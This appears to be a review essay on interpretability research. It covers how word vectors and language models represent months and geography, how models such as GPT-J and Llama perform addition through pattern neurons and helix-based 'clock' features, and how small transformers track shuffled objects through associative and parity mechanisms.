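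The theory leaves out how a language model uses context. Static word vectors place "May" off the circle of months because it is also a verb, and they can't use context to correct this. Gemma also misplaces "May" when given the word alone, but with the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer.

The proofs cover only word-vector methods, and a matching shape in Gemma doesn't prove that the same statistics caused it. Training language models on text with altered statistics would be a more direct test.

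### Removing direct co-occurrences

To test whether the circle depends on how often months occur together, Karkada and colleagues set every month–month score in the Wikipedia matrix to 0, the value for chance, and computed new vectors of 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out May), and the dot products of their vectors were close to the erased scores.

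Words other than the month names still carry information about the order of the months. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". When the researchers used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months still came out in order. They did not when the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

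The circle is so robust because all the seasonal words share its pattern, as the invented scores can illustrate. Suppose there are 1,200 seasonal words, 100 for each month, with the same scores as before. The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows a hundredfold, to 261. Erasing the scores among the twelve month names changes any eigenvalue by at most 2.7, about 1% of 261. Very long vectors could reproduce the erased entries, but shorter ones keep the shared pattern.

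The paper describes this test as removing all sentences that mention two months together, but the experiment edited the matrix instead. Deleting the sentences would also remove some of the links between months and seasonal words, so the circle might be less well preserved.

Static vectors can correctly relate two cities that are never mentioned together in the training text, using words that appear near both. A language model's success on such a pair is therefore not enough to show that it has an internal map.

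### Maps from newspapers

Researchers knew that text contains geographic information long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) used latent semantic analysis, an early word-vector method, to measure how similar the contexts of each pair of 50 large US cities were in samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s. They then plotted the cities in two dimensions, with cities that had similar contexts close together, and compared the two axes with longitude and latitude. They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same cities on a blank sheet.

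| Source of the map | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Web text, direct co-occurrence | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Students' average | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The web test addressed the worry that shared state names might explain the result, since newspaper stories often open with a city and its state. It counted only how often city names occurred within a few words of each other in a collection of a trillion words.

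These maps are poor, since even the best correlation accounts for only 37% of the variation in longitude. But the method received no coordinates, whereas a probe trains on the true ones. Without them, the method can't distinguish north from south or east from west, so a mirror image of the map would fit equally well.

### Axes that work only locally

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only a few labelled examples. They took the vectors that commercial embedding models produce for whole texts, subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones, and ranked the other texts along the resulting direction.

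Given three pairs of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the better of two models ranked the speeches in nearly chronological order (Kendall's τ of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random). Given two pairs of well-known places for each axis, the rankings correlated with latitude at 0.80 and with longitude at 0.94.

In daily news from 2020 to 2025, the method ordered days well when they fell between the examples, but an axis from one period did not reliably order the days before or after it. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis follows changes in what the news is about, not time in general.

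A curved timeline would have the same effect. On the invented circle of months, the direction from January to March puts the months in the right order up to May, then starts to reverse them. The news result doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be. Barenholtz's probes failed in a similar way on continents and periods missing from their training data.

Feuerstein and colleagues also suggest that one model may represent longitude as a loop, because it could order cities eastwards from Tokyo to Manhattan, across the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°. The evidence is weak because they fitted a separate axis to that stretch. Each text also named the city's country, so sorting by country would have helped put the cities in order.

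### Whether a statistical origin matters

Each word's position on a circle, line or map and a rule for how scores fall with distance are enough to determine these vectors, up to a rotation. In this sense, the representation of months and years is more compact than Othello-GPT's representation of the board, which has no known formula of this kind.

But the formula describes the training text and a learning method that keeps the text's strongest patterns, not a procedure for answering questions. Static word vectors have the same geometry, although no process moves around the circle. A language model could have the circle and still use another method to find the month six months after August. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does this, using ordinary addition.

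Barenholtz is more sceptical. He suggests that a model's vectors may be organised by how words relate to one another, not by what they refer to. One reply is that both could be true. Louwerse and Zwaan argue that people's knowledge of which places are close together shapes what they say, so language encodes geography. Similarly, someone who had never visited a country could still map its towns from a table of travel times between them.

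*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that map-like representations in human cognition don't strictly require spatial computation. If so, a model that lacks a spatial procedure may still represent space.

The reply seems right that a vector learned from text statistics can still represent the world. But a vector that only copies those statistics will also copy their distortions. In one newspaper sample, "New York" and "New Orleans" had a similarity of 0.88 out of 1, apparently because both contain "new". On Feuerstein and colleagues' map, the Statue of Liberty was far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas around the world.

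Cases like these, where text and geography disagree, could make a good test. A model that only reproduces associations from text should repeat the errors, while one that represents where places actually are should correct at least some of them. Gemma corrects one such distortion, in the word "May", but it does so by identifying which meaning of the word applies, which doesn't require information about the order of the months.

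## Addition and permutation tracking in language models

Addition has a well-known compact procedure. Someone who knows the sums of single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length. Llama-3.1-8B uses addition even to count months. Two research groups have studied how general-purpose language models add, partly in the same models, and one found a bag of heuristics while the other found an algorithm.

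Tracking objects as someone shuffles them also has a short solution. This task resembles Othello more closely than addition does, because the model has to keep a state up to date. A third group has studied how language models trained on the task solve it.

### Neurons that respond to number patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the open-weight models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and single-token answers, so the models could not write out any working.

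The researchers patched in activations from a different problem, as in the Leela experiments, to find which parts of the model matter. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads are enough for addition. Three of them copy the first number, the plus sign and the second number to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance across the four basic operations.

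Few neurons in those MLPs matter. The researchers took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total. For each neuron, they compared the problems that activated it most with the problems covered by simple rules. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if at least 60% of the problems overlapped, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

Consider 37 + 27. One of the paper's example neurons, in layer 16, responds when the first number is small. Another, in layer 17, responds when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, as both 37 and 27 do. A third, in layer 31, responds when the answer has a 6 in the tens place, and it raises the scores of 63, 163, 164 and similar numbers. No single neuron picks out 64, but several rules together can. Suppose three rules each add one point to the answers they fit:

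| Rule | 54 | 63 | 64 | 74 | 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tens digit is 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The last digit is 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is between 50 and 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time to check that the model uses them. Accuracy on problems the rule covers fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. They also switched off neurons chosen to match each problem. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off random heuristic neurons reduced it far less.

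These tests show that the neurons matter for the problems their rules describe, but not how a neuron detects that the answer to 37 + 27 has a 6 in the tens place. Detecting this already requires combining the two numbers.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine values, combined linearly, approximate the activations for a number a:

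a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first value grows linearly with a, and each remaining pair of values moves around a circle, so together they form a helix. Each pair completes one turn every time a increases by T, so the circle for T = 10 tracks the last digit and the circle for T = 2 tracks whether a is even.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activations at that number with the nine-value approximation of the original number's activations. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer 86% as much as restoring the full activations did. The figure was 73% for nine components from a standard compression method and 37% for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

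The proposed method of addition is the "Clock" algorithm, which researchers had earlier found in one-layer transformers trained on sums that wrap around. It adds the two numbers' angles on each circle:

| Period T | Position of 37 | Position of 27 | Sum, without full turns | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | 0 | 0, 2, 4, … |
| 5 | 2/5 turn | 2/5 turn | 4/5 turn | 4, 9, 14, … |
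| 10 | 7/10 turn | 7/10 turn | 4/10 turn | 4, 14, 24, … |
| 100 | 37/100 turn | 27/100 turn | 64/100 turn | 64, 164, … |

As Beckmann and Queloz explain for the one-layer network, a single circle also gives high scores to answers close to the right one, so the network combines several. If each circle counts equally, a possible answer n gets the score

cos(2π(n − 64)/2) + cos(2π(n − 64)/5) + cos(2π(n − 64)/10) + cos(2π(n − 64)/100).

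This is 4 for 64, 3.81 for 54 and 74, and only 1.12 for 63. It is also 4 for 164, so the model needs the line or some other signal to determine the hundreds digit.

The close scores for 54 and 74 fit the mistakes GPT-J makes. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. The answers that are 10 too low don't seem to come from failing to carry, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common when the last digits required a carry. They think the model goes wrong when it converts the sum's helix into an answer.

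In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. With all but about 1% of the neurons fixed at their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to that 1% with values from a formula that uses the helix's periods, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

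The central step is still missing from this account. Adding angles requires something like

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

and the researchers could not isolate this calculation in the model. A straight line would make addition much simpler, but small errors in position would matter more. When they fitted a line to GPT-J's representation of the numbers (R² of 0.997) and added along it, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 came out right, compared with more than 80% for the model.

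### Whether the two accounts conflict

A neuron can follow a pattern rule and also be part of a clock. The wave cos(2π(a − 2)/5) peaks at 2, 7, 12 and so on, so a neuron that fires near the peaks detects numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A wave in a + b with a period of 10 can also detect answers that end in 4. Switching off such neurons would hurt performance most on the matching problems under either account, so the knockout tests don't favour heuristics over the clock.

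Rules about a range of numbers are harder to derive from a short wave, but could come from the line or a long wave. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and other parts could account for the quarter of performance that the helix formula fails to recover. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

The best evidence for combining the accounts also comes from Llama. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that take part in addition, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. They form separate groups for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each neuron writes to the circle that matches its activity pattern. Someone examining one neuron could reasonably describe it as a rule, while a whole group computes the sum's position on a circle.

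The model uses the same neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 (6 + 8). Across such tests with months, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The extra 100 is an error one would expect, because the circles don't specify the hundreds digit. Even when the model got a months question wrong, this test recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so many errors come from converting the sum back into a month.

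Feucht and colleagues could also change the model's answers by moving its activations around the circles, but they had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original. Other signals probably contribute. Still, the pattern neurons and the clock look more like two descriptions of one mechanism than competing explanations, at least in part.

The addition mechanism is compact in that a few periods cover all the sums and several tasks share it. It is less compact neuron by neuron, because the formula for GPT-J has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 important neurons. Nobody has shown that a shorter rule generates those numbers.

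It also isn't a general procedure for adding numbers of any length. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when both numbers were below 100 and the prompt included an instruction to give only a number. Without that instruction, it got 23% right on sums of numbers up to 300. The larger numbers may not explain the whole drop, because the prompts differed, but GPT-J's representation also changes abruptly at 100. Both groups used numbers that fit in one token, and a model that reads each digit separately may well add differently.

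### Addition in a production model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million sparse features, mapped how these features affect one another on a given prompt, and tested their explanations by changing activations in the original model. They estimate that the maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

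One reader's summary, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, describes a language model's addition as learned heuristics and "lookup table" features. For example, one feature responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

A table for adding last digits needs only 100 entries and works for numbers of any size, so finding one in a model is weak evidence that the model relies on a bag of heuristics. People who add on paper use a similar table. The sparse features used to study the model may also make its computation look more like a table than it is, because they could divide a smooth wave into separate cases.

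Claude 3.5 Haiku can also combine a procedure with a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it identified Texas and then the capital of Texas, while also using a more direct association. Replacing the model's Texas features with California features changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

### Tracking shuffled objects

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow a set of objects through a sequence of shuffles. Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE. The shuffle 42315 moves the first object to position 4, the second to position 2, and so on, giving DBCAE. The shuffle 12534 then gives DBAEC. The models had to predict the order after every shuffle in sequences of 100.

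Computer scientists can translate many other tracking problems, including tracking the state of any finite automaton, into shuffles of five or more objects. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts problems with finitely many states into classes by difficulty. By its definitions, shuffling five objects belongs to the hardest, unrestricted class.

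The researchers mainly used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on text. They trained it further on 900,000 random sequences and kept another 100,000 for analysis. Applying one shuffle per layer would take about 100 layers, and this model has only 12. But any two shuffles combine into a single shuffle. For example, doing 42315 and then 12534 has the same effect as doing 32514.

The first mechanism they found, the associative algorithm, uses this fact. Each position holds the combined effect of the last two shuffles after one layer, the last four after two layers, and the last 2ˡ after l layers, so seven layers are enough for 128 shuffles. Othello has no such easy shortcut, because the discs a move flips depend on the board, and the combined effect of two moves may have no short description.

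The second mechanism first finds the parity of the whole sequence of shuffles. Every shuffle is equivalent to a series of swaps between two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is always the same for a given shuffle. The shuffle 42315 swaps only A and D, so it is odd, while 12534 takes two swaps and is even. To find the parity of a sequence, the network only has to check whether it contains an even or odd number of odd shuffles. This rules out half the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five objects. The network then identifies the correct one by combining shuffles as in the first mechanism.

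The parity shortcut gives only part of the answer, but unlike most heuristics, it is always right if the network counts correctly. There is good evidence that some networks use it. Linear probes could decode parity from their early layers, and a few of their attention heads attended mainly to odd shuffles. In networks tracking three objects, the activations formed a triangular prism, with parity along one axis and three groups of orders around it. When Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle and then restored some of a network's original activations, the network sometimes recovered everything about the order except its parity.

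Both kinds of network could handle sequences about twice as long with each extra layer, as expected if they use the associative algorithm. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step tracking. They caution that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient to establish a mechanism, so the real computation may include other parts.

### Which mechanism training produces

Li and colleagues could tell early in training which mechanism a network would learn. Networks that came to use the parity shortcut learned parity for the full 100 shuffles before they learned the exact order. The others learned parity and order together, and they usually learned faster and handled longer sequences better.

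Architecture and starting weights mattered more than size:

| Networks | Mechanism learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without earlier training on text | Roughly half each |
| Pythia, with earlier training on text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, from random weights | Mostly parity first |
| Either, first trained on sequences with topic-like statistics | Associative |
| Either, from random weights and first trained to predict parity | Parity first |

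Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a network learned. Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them had no clear effect, as two of five GPT-2 networks learned the associative algorithm and three learned parity first.

So training can favour a compact procedure when the task is hard to do any other way. Three objects allow 6¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 shuffles, and because the shuffles are random, a network can't rely on memorising common sequences. But training does not reliably produce the more robust of two procedures. Even the associative networks failed on sequences much longer than those in training, although 12 layers could in principle combine thousands of shuffles. A short description of what a network does within its training range therefore may not hold outside it.

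A compact procedure can also contain tables. Each layer has to combine any two shuffles, which it could do with a table of 36 entries for three objects or 14,400 for five. The part of the parity-first mechanism that works out the exact order seems brittle, and Li and colleagues suspect it may rely on heuristics or memorised cases.

Ordinary text puts much less pressure on a model to add well. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. The pattern neurons developed gradually and already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at step 23,000, with no sign that they had replaced another method. The study's tests would probably also detect parts of a clock, so the result doesn't show that the model started with unrelated rules.

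All these models are far from current frontier systems. The shuffling networks are tiny, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow situations in ordinary text. The addition studies used models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the newest model discussed here, is two years old. Newer systems can also write out intermediate steps instead of doing the whole computation in one pass through their layers.
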